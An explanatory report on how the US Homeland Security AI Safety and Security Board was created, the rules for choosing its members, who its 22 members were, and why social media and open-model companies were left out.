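# Who sat on the US Homeland Security AI Safety and Security Board, and how they were chosen

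## What was the board, and what rules governed the choice of its members?

The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board was a committee of outsiders that advised the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) on the use of artificial intelligence in critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means the 16 sectors, such as energy, transport, water and finance, whose failure the US government treats as a national danger. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, announced the board on 26 April 2024 and named 22 members, most of them chief executives. The board could only make recommendations, and it ended in 2025.

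In its launch announcement, DHS describes itself as responsible for the overall security and resilience of critical infrastructure (full text in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors*, 2024). Private companies own and run much of that infrastructure, so the department depends heavily on their information and cooperation. Mayorkas told the Wall Street Journal that a failure to deploy AI safely in this setting "can be devastating" (quoted in Morris, *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, and more join the federal AI safety board*, 2024).

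### The mandate in Executive Order 14110

President Biden ordered the board's creation in section 4.3(a)(v) of Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The board was one of five tasks in section 4.3(a) concerning AI and critical infrastructure, and the only one that brought in outsiders by design. Under the other four, agencies with authority over a sector had to assess how AI might expose it to critical failures, physical attacks and cyber attacks. The Treasury had to report on how financial institutions should manage AI-specific cyber risks. DHS had to work an existing federal framework for managing AI risk into the safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, and White House officials were then to coordinate steps towards making those guidelines mandatory.

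The White House's *EO 14110* (2023) gives little detail about who the outside members should be. It states that the committee "shall include AI experts from the private sector, academia, and government, as appropriate". The list omits civil rights groups and civil society more broadly, although a few pages earlier the order directs the Secretary of Energy to consult "private AI laboratories, academia, civil society, and third-party evaluators" about tools for testing AI models. "Shall include" sets a minimum, so Mayorkas was free to seat civil rights leaders, but the order did not instruct him to.

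### The establishment notice

The Department of Homeland Security published the membership rules on 29 April 2024, three days after it announced the members. The rules take up about a page of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, in a notice titled *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024). Its summary includes the sentence "This Notice is not a solicitation for membership."

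The board could have at most 35 "Representative Members", a legal category that is important for ethics rules, plus the Secretary. Mayorkas filled 22 of those 35 places. For comparison, the median federal advisory committee had 16 members in fiscal year 2020, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024).

The Secretary chaired the board and set its direction, but had no vote. This was a limited restraint, because the board's only output was advice to the Secretary. The Secretary also picked a vice chair for a two-year term, which he could renew twice.

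The Secretary alone chose the members. They served "at the pleasure of the Secretary", so he could remove any of them at any time without giving a reason. Each term lasted two years, and he could reappoint a member for up to two more terms, so nobody could serve for longer than six years. If the board ended, all appointments ended automatically.

The remaining rules concern the mix of members. DHS promised a board with diverse professional and technical expertise, and said it would seek members who reflected "the diversity of the AI community". It listed the same three groups as Biden's order. Its Office of Partnership and Engagement was responsible for ensuring that the membership was balanced and included a cross-section of people with an interest in the department's duties and authorities. The Secretary had to appoint members "without regard to political affiliation".

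DHS reserved no seats for academics, water utilities or any other group, and it did not cap the share that could go to AI companies. A Secretary could therefore have followed these rules and chosen a very different board.

### The exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act

Most committees of this kind fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), which Congress passed in 1972 because it thought that advisory committees had multiplied and that too little of their work was visible. Mayorkas exempted the board under section 871(a) of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 (6 U.S.C. § 451(a)). That section lets the Secretary set up any advisory committee he thinks necessary, appoint its members and exempt it from FACA, provided he publishes a notice "identifying its purpose and membership". DHS met this condition with a notice that gives the rules for membership but doesn't name the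 members, whose names appeared in the press announcement. A committee formed under section 871 lapses after two years unless the Secretary extends it in writing.

The exemption removed many requirements. Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), a FACA committee must open its meetings to the public and accept statements from interested people. It must keep detailed minutes of who came, what they discussed and what they concluded. It must also make its working papers, drafts and reports available for inspection, unless freedom-of-information law exempts them. Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain that the agency must also announce each meeting at least 15 days ahead and file a charter for the committee, and that the membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented".

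DHS gave one reason for setting these rules aside, "the sensitive nature of the subject matter involved", and used the phrase twice without expanding on it. The department had made a fuller argument nearly twenty years earlier, in a notice on exempting critical infrastructure committees (Department of Homeland Security, 2006). The notice relied on a warning from the department's own advisory council that if companies' confidential exchanges with the government became public, enemies could learn where an attack on one piece of infrastructure would cause failures in others. On this view, a grid operator will not describe its weak points in a public meeting.

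That is a serious argument, but it does not quite justify the whole exemption. FACA already allows an agency head to close all or part of a meeting on certain grounds, if he gives the reasons in writing and the committee publishes a summary of its activities at least once a year. Mayorkas could have kept the board under FACA and closed the sessions that dealt with vulnerabilities. The case for a full exemption is presumably that companies would know in advance that nothing they said would come out through a dispute over a particular meeting or document. But much of the board's work was general guidance that DHS always meant to publish, and the need to keep vulnerabilities secret is a poor reason to discuss that guidance in private.

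The exemption from FACA had a limited effect on the choice of members, because the act sets no fixed procedure for appointments and does not require agencies to invite nominations. Some agencies invite them anyway. The Department of Agriculture advertises in the Federal Register for people to advise it on grain inspection, and the Department of Commerce said the first members of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a separate body that advises the President, were experts nominated by the public. DHS could have run an open call for its own board, with or without FACA, but decided not to.

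The board did lose an enforceable standard of balance. FACA's test concerns members' points of view, but the department substituted one based on expertise and an interest in the work of DHS, which a board could pass even if its members agreed about nearly everything that mattered. *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure, notes that people have gone to court over whether committees meet FACA's balance requirement. Critics of the board could not sue on that basis because the board was outside FACA.

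### Representatives, not government employees

The rule in the notice that may have the largest practical effect is that all members had to be Representative Members, and none could serve as a "Special Government Employee".

A Special Government Employee is an outside expert who works for the government, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365. According to Stuessy and Marchsteiner, these employees must exercise independent judgement on the government's behalf, file a financial disclosure statement, and negotiate a remedy with the agency if a conflict of interest turns up. They are also subject to section 208 of title 18, the criminal statute on financial conflicts.

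A Representative Member, by contrast, speaks for an outside organisation or a recognisable group, such as an industry or a labour union, and is expected to give advice that favours it. Representatives are not government employees, so the conflict-of-interest statutes do not apply to them and agencies do not review them for conflicts. A chief executive could therefore advise DHS on rules of conduct for AI developers while running an AI developer and holding its shares, without disclosing anything to the department. The safeguard under this model is the mix of members, so it depends heavily on the balance rule, which nobody outside the department could enforce.

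The FACA exemption did not cause this gap. As ACUS notes, FACA contains no conflict-of-interest rules for committee members; those come from the criminal law on government employees. A board under FACA made up entirely of representatives would have had the same gap. Section 871 also allowed DHS to appoint Special Government Employees, but DHS chose representatives, who do not have to make disclosures. Congress expected Special Government Employees to sit on exempt committees, because it wrote into section 871(a) that they can receive a certification under section 208, a form of waiver for advisers when the government's need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

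The label "representative" fit some members better than others. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules for the executive branch, has issued guidance on how agencies should distinguish representatives from Special Government Employees. Stuessy and Marchsteiner summarise the guidance as telling officials to consider, among other things, whether the member is paid and whether the member speaks on behalf of the federal government. They also cite a 1993 letter from the same office for the expectation that a representative will bring a particular bias. By that standard, the head of an airline or a chipmaker is a natural representative. A scholar fits less well. Biden's order calls for "AI experts", DHS announced that Mayorkas had "selected these experts", and someone the government picks for personal knowledge looks more like a Special Government Employee than the delegate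 of an interest. One of the 22 members, Arati Prabhakar, directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. She was a federal official in a category that, according to the Congressional Research Service, excludes government employees, and DHS did not create a separate type of seat for her in the notice.

### How Mayorkas described his choices

These rules left the choice of members almost entirely to Mayorkas's judgement. He told reporters on 26 April that he had been personally involved in picking them, according to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure* (2024). When criticism of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came up, Mayorkas said he had "no hesitation" about choosing him.

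Mayorkas's main criterion that day was usefulness. *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board* (Shepardson, 2024), a Reuters report, says he wanted "practical solutions", not a board "focused on theory", and thought it very important to include "key developers" of the technology. ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* adds that he wanted the developers for their experience and their power over where AI goes next. That power is a reason to include them, but it also would have made a conflict-of-interest review worthwhile.

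He had other criteria for other seats. On the same call, The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder* reports, he spoke of "leaders in the civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy communities", which went beyond the three groups in Biden's order. Northwest Asian Weekly's *Seattle mayor, tech CEOs and others join government AI safety board* (2024) quotes him praising the two elected officials he had chosen, a governor and a mayor, as "already ahead of the curve" on AI. After the board's first meeting in May, he told a security conference in San Francisco that members had described civil rights and civil liberties as "part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as 'Part and Parcel'*. This tied the civil rights seats to the board's purpose, but he was reporting what he had heard at the meeting, so it is weak evidence of why he had invited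 civil rights leaders.

Mayorkas gave a tidier account of the selection when DHS released voluntary guidelines on AI in critical infrastructure, written in consultation with the board, on 14 November 2024 (Boak 2024, Associated Press). At the press briefing, he said he had sought leaders in their fields who "collectively would represent each integral part of the ecosystem" that shapes how AI enters critical infrastructure (quoted in Biometric Update, *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*). He listed five parts: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector.

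The new guidelines assign responsibilities to the same five groups. Mayorkas may have had this grouping in mind in April, and the guidelines may have grown out of it. It seems at least as likely that he was describing his earlier choices in the terms of the guidelines he was launching, since in April he had counted academia as a separate group, and by November universities came under civil society. He also said he expected members to put the guidelines into practice and get other organisations to follow. That expectation makes sense because the guidelines are voluntary, and it would explain a preference for people who run large organisations over people who study them, though he did not make that connection himself.

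Mayorkas publicly gave a reason for leaving out social media companies, but there is little public information about why others were left out. DHS published no list of the people he considered, and nothing public shows who suggested names to him, whether any company lobbied for a seat, or whether anyone turned him down. It is also unclear why he stopped at 22 members with 13 places free. The launch announcement names no vice chair. FACA would have filled few of these gaps, because it opens the records of a working committee, and Mayorkas chose the members before the committee existed.

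## Who were the 22 members, and whom did each represent?

DHS announced the members in an alphabetical list of names and posts, which SecurityInfoWatch reprinted. The department called them representatives "from a range of sectors" but did not say which interest each represented. The last two columns below are therefore inferred from the members' posts.

| Member | Post in April 2024 | Group | Interest represented |
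|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | CEO, OpenAI | Technology company | AI developers |
| Dario Amodei | CEO and co-founder, Anthropic | Technology company | AI developers |
| Satya Nadella | Chairman and CEO, Microsoft | Technology company | Cloud computing, software and AI |
| Sundar Pichai | CEO, Alphabet (parent of Google) | Technology company | AI, search and cloud computing |
| Adam Selipsky | CEO, Amazon Web Services | Technology company | Cloud computing |
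| Arvind Krishna | Chairman and CEO, IBM | Technology company | Computing and AI for businesses |
| Shantanu Narayen | Chair and CEO, Adobe | Technology company | Software for images and documents |
| Jensen Huang | President and CEO, Nvidia | Technology company | AI chips |
| Lisa Su | Chair and CEO, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) | Technology company | AI chips |
| Chuck Robbins | Chair and CEO, Cisco; chair, Business Roundtable | Technology company | Network equipment; large employers |
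| Ed Bastian | CEO, Delta Air Lines | Infrastructure or defence company | Airlines |
| Vicki Hollub | President and CEO, Occidental Petroleum | Infrastructure or defence company | Oil and gas |
| Kathy Warden | Chair, CEO and president, Northrop Grumman | Infrastructure or defence company | Defence contractors |
| Alexandra Reeve Givens | President and CEO, Center for Democracy and Technology | Civil society | Digital rights and privacy |
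| Damon Hewitt | President and executive director, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | Civil society | Civil rights law |
| Maya Wiley | President and CEO, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Civil society | Civil rights organisations |
| Rumman Chowdhury | CEO, Humane Intelligence | Civil society | Independent testing of AI |
| Fei-Fei Li | Co-director, Stanford Human-centered Artificial Intelligence Institute | Research institution | Academic AI research |
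| Nicol Turner Lee | Senior fellow and director, Center for Technology Innovation, Brookings Institution | Research institution | Technology policy research |
| Bruce Harrell | Mayor of Seattle; chair, Technology and Innovation Committee, US Conference of Mayors | Public official | Cities |
| Wes Moore | Governor of Maryland | Public official | States |
| Arati Prabhakar | Assistant to the President for Science and Technology; director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Public official | Federal science policy |

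### How the seats divided

Thirteen of the 22 members (59%) led companies. Ten of them (45% of the board) led technology companies, making this the largest group, two seats short of a majority. Of the other nine members, four came from civil society, three were public officials and two came from research institutions.

Some of these placements are judgement calls. Chowdhury was a chief executive, but Humane Intelligence is a non-profit, and The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder, CEOs of Microsoft, Nvidia* put her among "civil rights leaders and academics". Counting CEOs instead of companies gives 16, because Chowdhury, Givens and Wiley were also CEOs. OpenAI is counted as a company here, although a non-profit controlled its business in 2024. Turner Lee could go under civil society, since Brookings is a think tank and not a university, and Northrop Grumman could count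 as a technology company. Companies held a majority under any of these choices, with 12 of the 22 seats even if Altman is excluded.

It is harder to say how far the members "represented" anyone beyond their own employers. Glynn's *Federal Advisory Committee Appointments* (2005), written for the Office of Government Ethics, lists signs that a committee member is a spokesperson for an outside group. For example, the member may have authority to bind the group to a position, consult it regularly during the term, or have access to its confidential information. Glynn also thought representative status more likely when outside groups have a large role in choosing members.

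By these criteria, a chief executive represents their company very well but their industry rather poorly. Bastian could commit Delta to a policy, but he couldn't commit United. Mayorkas also chose the members himself, and there is no public sign that the airlines nominated Bastian or that the chipmakers agreed on Huang and Su. So the right-hand column of the table is best read as the interest each member knew from the inside, rather than a group that had chosen them as its representative.

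### The technology companies

Altman and Amodei ran companies whose main business is building AI models. Nadella, Pichai and Selipsky ran the three largest cloud businesses, which rent computing power to AI developers and to banks, hospitals and utilities that want to use AI. Nvidia and AMD design the chips used to train and run AI models, and pay other firms to manufacture them. Cisco sells the routers and switches that connect computer networks, and IBM sells computing services and AI to large organisations.

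Adobe is the least obvious choice for a board on critical infrastructure, and DHS did not explain it. One possible reason is that Adobe had spent several years promoting a system for recording an image's origin and edits. On the day of the launch, a reporter asked Mayorkas about the fake, AI-generated calls in President Biden's voice that went to New Hampshire voters in January 2024. He answered that such incidents were why the country needed the board, according to The Record. He also mentioned "shallow fakes", which are real videos or pictures slightly changed to alter their message.

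The ten companies had overlapping interests. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, Amazon and Alphabet had both invested in Anthropic, and Nvidia sold chips to most of the others. They competed hard, and they would probably have disagreed about how to split responsibility between a model's developer and the cloud company that hosts it. They had more reason to agree on how to split responsibility between the technology industry as a whole and its customers.

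DHS published statements from 13 of the 22 members, including seven from this group but not Altman, Pichai or Huang. Most are polite and general. The more specific ones tend to reflect the company's business. Krishna, for example, said that AI can analyse information about threats at scale and so help defend infrastructure against cyberattacks, a service IBM sells. Amodei focused more on safety policy, saying Anthropic had "advocated for efforts to test the safety of frontier AI systems", meaning the most capable models of the day.

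### Airlines, oil and defence

Bastian, Hollub and Warden represented large organisations whose main business isn't AI. If an airline relies on a faulty model, for example, it has to deal with any cancelled flights even if another company built the model.

Bastian's statement was the most concrete of the 13. He said AI was already making air travel more reliable through "crew resourcing and turbulence prediction". He wanted companies to deploy it without disrupting transport infrastructure or "millions of critical transportation jobs", and none of the others mentioned jobs.

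DHS published nothing from Hollub or Warden, so their contribution can only be inferred. Occidental produces oil and gas. Northrop Grumman builds military aircraft and spacecraft, mostly for governments, and it also develops autonomous systems, which puts Warden closer to the technology companies than the other two. Bastian and Hollub were therefore the only two company heads outside the technology industry whose companies provided something ordinary Americans use every day.

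### Civil rights groups, AI testing and research

Givens, Hewitt and Wiley led established advocacy organisations. Givens's Center for Democracy and Technology works on privacy and free expression online, and Hewitt's Lawyers' Committee brings civil rights cases. Wiley's Leadership Conference is a coalition of more than 200 national organisations, so she had a better claim than most members to speak for a wide group.

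Wiley's statement supports having civil rights leaders on an infrastructure board. She argued that infrastructure helps to determine whether everyone has "equal access to information, goods, and services", and warned about "the spread of bias and hate speech online". The first point is the stronger one for this board. If a utility used a biased model to decide which neighbourhoods get their power back first after a storm, people would suffer without any attack or malfunction, and a board that considered only those risks could miss the harm.

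The concern came up at the board's first meeting, on 6 May 2024. The Record's *Mayorkas* reports that members discussed the civil rights implications of the department's own use of AI, and that several warned of the "potential perpetuation of implicit bias". Mayorkas did not name them, so it is unclear whether the warnings came only from the civil rights leaders. The discussion also went beyond the board's stated purpose, which did not cover the department's own software. By then, DHS was using AI in dozens of ways, including to handle hurricane damage claims.

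Chowdhury had experience testing AI systems built by others. In August 2023 Humane Intelligence helped run a public event in Las Vegas where over 2,000 people tried to make chatbots produce false or harmful answers. The chatbots included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, whose chief executives also sat on the board. In her statement, Chowdhury asked that the benefits of AI be "equitable and tangible".

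Li was the only member whose listed post was at a university. She is a computer scientist best known for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that helped bring about modern image recognition. Turner Lee studies technology policy, including who lacks internet access and why. Academia held only one or two of the 22 seats, depending on whether Turner Lee is counted, although Biden's order had mentioned it by name.

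Scholars were an awkward fit for a board of representatives. Glynn discussed a very similar case, in which the law creating a committee calls for a "representative" from a university with expertise in natural science. She thought the word might describe only the person's background, and would not by itself make that person a spokesperson for anyone. This seems to describe Li's position.

### The public officials, and Prabhakar's seat

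Moore and Harrell represented state and city governments, which buy AI, regulate some of the companies that use it, and run much infrastructure. Harrell's committee post at the US Conference of Mayors also gave him a way to reach other cities. DHS listed no similar role for Moore. Both fit fairly easily on a board of outsiders because federal law treats state and local officials as nonfederal members of an advisory committee.

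Prabhakar's position is stranger, because a Representative Member is not supposed to be a government employee. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) also describes "ex officio" members, who sit on a committee because of the federal office they hold and only while they hold it. That category would suit the director of a White House office, but the Department of Homeland Security had not provided for ex officio members.

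The most likely explanation is careless drafting. Biden's order called for the board to include AI experts from government, and DHS kept that instruction but wrote a membership rule with company executives in mind. DHS may instead have given "Representative Member" its own meaning, since it never defined the term and had exempted the board from the law under which such membership categories normally apply. But it contrasted the term with "Special Government Employee" and cited the statute that defines that status, so it was probably using the standard meaning.

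The mismatch made little difference to the ethics rules that bound Prabhakar. According to Glynn, federal employees who join a committee remain subject to the rules of their regular job, so she had duties that Altman or Huang did not. The mismatch matters more to the board's makeup. Prabhakar was Biden's science adviser, so only 21 of the 22 people advising a member of his cabinet were outside advisers.

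### The roster against the 16 sectors

Mayorkas told reporters that the board would advise on AI across all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, giving examples such as financial services and food and agriculture. The table below takes the sectors from *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, the official list kept by DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It separates company heads from public officials, because overseeing a city department is different from running a utility.

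| Sector | Company head on the board | Public official with some responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Hollub (Occidental's chemicals business) | None |
| Commercial facilities | None | None |
| Communications | Robbins, in part (network equipment) | None |
| Critical manufacturing | Warden, in part (aircraft) | None |
| Dams | None | Harrell (Seattle's hydroelectric dams) |
| Defence industrial base | Warden | None |
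| Emergency services | None | Harrell, Moore |
| Energy | Hollub | Harrell (Seattle's electric utility) |
| Financial services | None | None |
| Food and agriculture | None | None |
| Government services and facilities | None | Harrell, Moore, Prabhakar |
| Healthcare and public health | None | Moore (state health department) |
| Information technology | All ten technology company heads | None |
| Nuclear reactors, materials and waste | None | None |
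| Transportation systems | Bastian | Moore (port and airport of Baltimore) |
| Water and wastewater | None | Harrell (Seattle's water utility) |

Nine of the 16 sectors had no company head on the board, and four of those had no public official either: commercial facilities, finance, food and agriculture, and nuclear power. Harrell could be counted as partly representing water, because Seattle owns its water and electricity utilities, but nobody seems to have presented him as a utility operator.

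Some of the matches are also weak. DHS said that the board's recommendations would help "pipeline and power grid operators, and internet service providers", but none of the 13 companies was mainly in any of those businesses. In her statement on the launch, Prabhakar named "our energy system, banking, health care, and communications" as systems that needed protection from AI risks, but the board included no bank, hospital or telephone company.

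Mayorkas left 13 places empty, so he had room to fill these gaps. He may have thought DHS could hear from the missing sectors in other ways. Each sector has a federal agency that deals with it day to day, such as the Treasury for finance, and Robbins had contact with the heads of large banks through the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. Many questions about AI are also much the same for hospitals and airlines. But a water utility with a small technical staff would face problems that Microsoft and Delta don't, and it is hard to see who on this board would have raised them.

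### Changes during 2024

The first known change affected Amazon's seat. On 14 May 2024, 18 days after DHS named the board and eight days after its first meeting, Amazon announced that Selipsky was stepping down as head of Amazon Web Services. His successor was Matt Garman, who had run the division's sales and marketing (Del Rey, 2024, *Amazon AWS CEO Adam Selipsky is out*). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote to staff that when Selipsky took the job three years earlier, several insiders could have led the business in the long term but would benefit from a few more years of experience. That sounds like a planned handover, so Amazon may have known when Selipsky joined the board that he would soon leave the post that had earned him the seat.

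It is not clear whether Garman took over the seat. DHS had a rule for replacing a vice chair who left early, but not for replacing an ordinary member. If Selipsky was there to represent Amazon Web Services, his successor was the natural replacement, although Mayorkas would still have had to appoint him. Healthcare IT News' *DHS intros framework for AI safety and security, in healthcare and elsewhere* still listed AWS among the organisations with leaders on the board in November 2024. This is weak evidence that Garman had joined, because the passage describes the board that Mayorkas first gathered in May and does not name a person for AWS.

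In September 2024 Li publicly launched World Labs, an AI start-up that she had co-founded and led as chief executive. From then on the board's one university member was also running an AI company, so a count by occupation could put company heads at 14. FedScoop's *DHS secretary hopes Trump admin will preserve agency’s AI board* named her as still a member that November, along with Altman, Amodei and Prabhakar.

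The board's size by then is also uncertain. On 14 November, when DHS released its voluntary guidelines, Mayorkas said that all 23 members supported them, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. He may have added someone since April, or he may have been counting himself, since he belonged to the board as its chair. Federal News Network did not name a new member.

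## Why were Meta, X and other social media companies left out?

Mayorkas said he deliberately left out social media companies because he did not think their business was central to the board's work. That explains X's absence fairly well, but it explains less well the absence of Meta, which was also a leading AI developer, and of Elon Musk, who ran an AI company separate from X.

### What Mayorkas said

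FedScoop gives the fullest account; its reporter asked Mayorkas about the omission on the press call of 26 April 2024. Mayorkas called social media "a discrete line of endeavor" and said he did not feel it was "really within the center of what we are focused upon". FedScoop adds that social media companies are not technically part of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. That seems to be the reporter's own explanation, though Mayorkas may have made the same point.

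The Stack reported more bluntly that Mayorkas said he had specifically excluded companies like Meta, and DailyAI reported that he "deliberately" chose not to include them. McKay gives much the same account in *DHS Establishes AI Safety and Security Board with Industry Leaders*. None of these reports quotes Mayorkas naming Meta, X, Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. SecurityWeek's *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board*, an Associated Press story, notes that Meta and X were absent but gives no reason.

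No rule required Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas to leave out social media companies. In its notice establishing the board, the department did not bar any industry, and it defined the board's scope loosely, as topics that "can include, but need not be limited to" emerging risks, advice on threats and guardrails for infrastructure operators. The board also had room for more members, with 13 places still empty.

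### Who counted as a social media company?

Alphabet and Microsoft had seats on the board even though they own very large social media services, YouTube and LinkedIn, so Mayorkas must have meant companies whose main business is social media. That distinction is reasonable because Alphabet and Microsoft also ran large cloud businesses, while Meta had none and earned nearly all its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram.

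But Shepardson reported that Mayorkas had also wanted "key developers" of AI, and Meta was plainly one. It had released Llama 3, the latest version of its main AI model, eight days before the board's launch. It had also just built a new version of its AI assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, according to Goldman (2024), in *Big Tech is pouring hundreds of billions into AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't run pipelines or power grids either. They presumably had seats because they built AI models that infrastructure operators might use, and Meta built such models too.

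The stated reason fits Musk even less well, because Mayorkas could have given him a seat without treating X as critical infrastructure. Musk owned X, but Linda Yaccarino was its chief executive. He ran xAI, which offered its chatbot, Grok, to X's subscribers but was a separate company until it bought X in March 2025. xAI was young and much smaller than OpenAI, and Mayorkas could have left it out for that reason alone. But Musk also ran SpaceX, a defence contractor whose Starlink service provides internet access by satellite, and the board had no internet service provider.

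Mayorkas said on the call that he had already talked to experts about "shallow fakes", particularly ahead of the 2024 election, The Record reports. People mostly see these altered videos on social media, so Meta and X would have known a lot about how they spread.

### The focus on infrastructure

Only Mayorkas's explanation has direct evidence to support it, and he was consistent about the board's purpose. After its first meeting, he said the board stood out for its focus on critical infrastructure and the "practical application of AI", according to GovCIO.

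Paul Roetzer, founder of a company that teaches marketers about AI, found this plausible. He pointed out that Zuckerberg, Musk and other supporters of open models were missing, but he thought it made sense to seat executives from oil and aviation, who can explain how energy and transport work without being AI experts. Marketing AI Institute's *Sam Altman, Other AI Leaders (Though Not All) Join Homeland Security* concludes from his remarks that DHS was probably looking for the people who could help most with infrastructure.

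However, Mayorkas did not apply this test strictly. Adobe got a seat, although its link to infrastructure is hardly stronger than Meta's. Most of the 16 infrastructure sectors had no company head on the board. The simplest explanation is that he sorted companies by their best-known products, which grouped Meta with X instead of with OpenAI. This is an inference, but it fits his words and doesn't require a hidden motive.

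### The dispute over DHS and social media

Mayorkas also had a political reason to leave out social media companies. In April 2022 he told Congress that DHS had set up a "Disinformation Governance Board" to coordinate its work against false information. The announcement dominated headlines from the hearing, according to PolitiFact. Critics accused the department of planning to police speech, and DHS shut the board down within four months.

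A related dispute was still going on in 2024 over CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, which had passed reports of false posts to social media companies. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana, in *Missouri v. Biden*, limited contacts between several federal agencies and the platforms. In a letter to Mayorkas the following month, the House Judiciary Committee (2023) disputed his testimony on the subject and accused CISA of having "indiscriminately flagged" posts to the platforms, including Americans' constitutionally protected speech. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in March 2024 and had not ruled when Mayorkas named the AI board.

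A seat for Meta or X could have caused trouble. The head of a social media company would have been advising the Secretary of Homeland Security in closed meetings during an election year, on a board the Secretary had just linked to election fakes. Republicans in Congress would probably have asked what else the two discussed.

However, none of the reports on the board's launch connects the dispute to the choice of members, and DHS was not avoiding social media companies in general. On 17 April 2024, nine days before it announced the board, the department launched Know2Protect, a campaign against the sexual exploitation of children online. The White House's *DHS Launches Know2Protect Public Awareness Campaign* lists Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, among the partners. Meta agreed to promote the campaign on Facebook and Instagram, and Snap gave it free advertising. CBS News shows that Mayorkas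 appeared on television that day with Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety.

This weakens the political explanation but does not rule it out. Hardly anyone objects to a campaign against child abuse, whereas advice on AI could easily have led to arguments about what people may post.

### Open models and their absent developers

Some critics suspected that Meta was left out because of its approach to AI rather than its social media platforms. Meta released Llama as an open-weight model, meaning that it published the trained parameters so that others could download, run and change the model. xAI had done the same with Grok-1 in March 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to their main models but kept the parameters private. DailyAI asked whether Mayorkas had left out Meta and xAI because of their platforms or because of their "open-source AI strategy", but its only evidence for the second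 possibility was the list of members.

The list gives the suspicion some support. Goldman points out that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Databricks, which had recently released one, were also missing. The Stack adds the Allen Institute, a non-profit that argues for open research. None of them is a social media company, so the reason Mayorkas gave doesn't explain their absence. But they were also much smaller or less famous than most of the companies he chose, so a preference for big names would also have excluded them.

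There is also evidence against a bias towards closed models. Google had released its open-weight Gemma models in February 2024, and Microsoft had published a small open-weight model, Phi-3, days before the board's launch, although DailyAI described the models released by OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Anthropic as all proprietary. IBM had founded the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, with Meta in December 2023, and AMD was a member. Nvidia and AMD could sell chips to people running either kind of model. In July 2024 the Department of Commerce, which Biden had ordered to study open-weight models, advised against restricting them for the time being. That advice came from another department, so it is weak evidence of Mayorkas's views, but it makes a general policy of excluding open developers less likely.

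The best-known reaction came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. "We were snubbed," he wrote on X on 28 April, in reply to Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity. LeCun gave no reason, although Benzinga (2024) presented his post as revealing why Zuckerberg was not on the board. The post suggests that DHS had not invited Meta, rather than that Meta had turned down a seat, which matches what Mayorkas said.

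Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at the software security company AppOmni, generally welcomed the board and told ITPro that it could help DHS, AI companies and infrastructure operators share what they knew. But he worried that the makers of closed models had an incentive to recommend against open ones for "safety reasons", because that advice would also help their sales.

This matters because infrastructure operators have to choose between open and closed models. Suppose a water utility wants a language model to search its maintenance records. With a closed model, it would usually send those records to another company's servers, and that company could watch for misuse and fix faults centrally. With an open-weight model, the utility could store the records on its own computers and keep using the model even if the developer went out of business, but it would have to secure and update the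 system itself. Attackers could also download the same model and remove its safeguards, and the developer couldn't take it back.

A sensible adviser could recommend either option, depending on the utility's staff and the sensitivity of its data. If the head of OpenAI recommended the closed model, DHS would struggle to tell whether this was good security advice, a sales pitch or both. Zuckerberg would have had the opposite bias. The natural way for a board of representatives to handle such biases is to include people with competing interests and let them argue.

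Thacker's objection does not depend on why Mayorkas left Meta out. Even if Mayorkas never thought about open models, he gave seats to the heads of the two best-known closed-model developers and none to the head of a company that had made open weights its main strategy. IBM's Arvind Krishna partly filled the gap, since he had his own reasons to defend open models. The board met in private, so we don't know whether he did.

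### The White House meeting of May 2023

The Biden administration had left Zuckerberg off a prominent list of AI executives before. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House to discuss the risks of AI, and President Biden dropped in. Meta was not invited. An official said the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space", especially in consumer products, according to *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited* (Mollman, 2023).

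That judgement on Meta was harsh but defensible at the time. Zuckerberg had mentioned AI more than 20 times in his opening remarks on an earnings call the week before, and the company had a respected research laboratory. But it had no popular chatbot to compete with ChatGPT, and its chief technology officer expected it to start making money from generative AI only by December.

All four companies from the 2023 meeting got seats on Mayorkas's board, but Meta was again left out. The earlier explanation would no longer have worked, because by April 2024 Meta had added an AI assistant to its main apps. His reason was Meta's line of business, not its position in AI.

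In July 2023, between the two episodes, the White House announced voluntary AI safety promises from seven companies, including Meta. The administration was therefore willing to work with Meta on AI safety, though the change of reason might suggest that it simply didn't want to include Zuckerberg. Different people also drew up the two lists, since Mayorkas chose the board himself.

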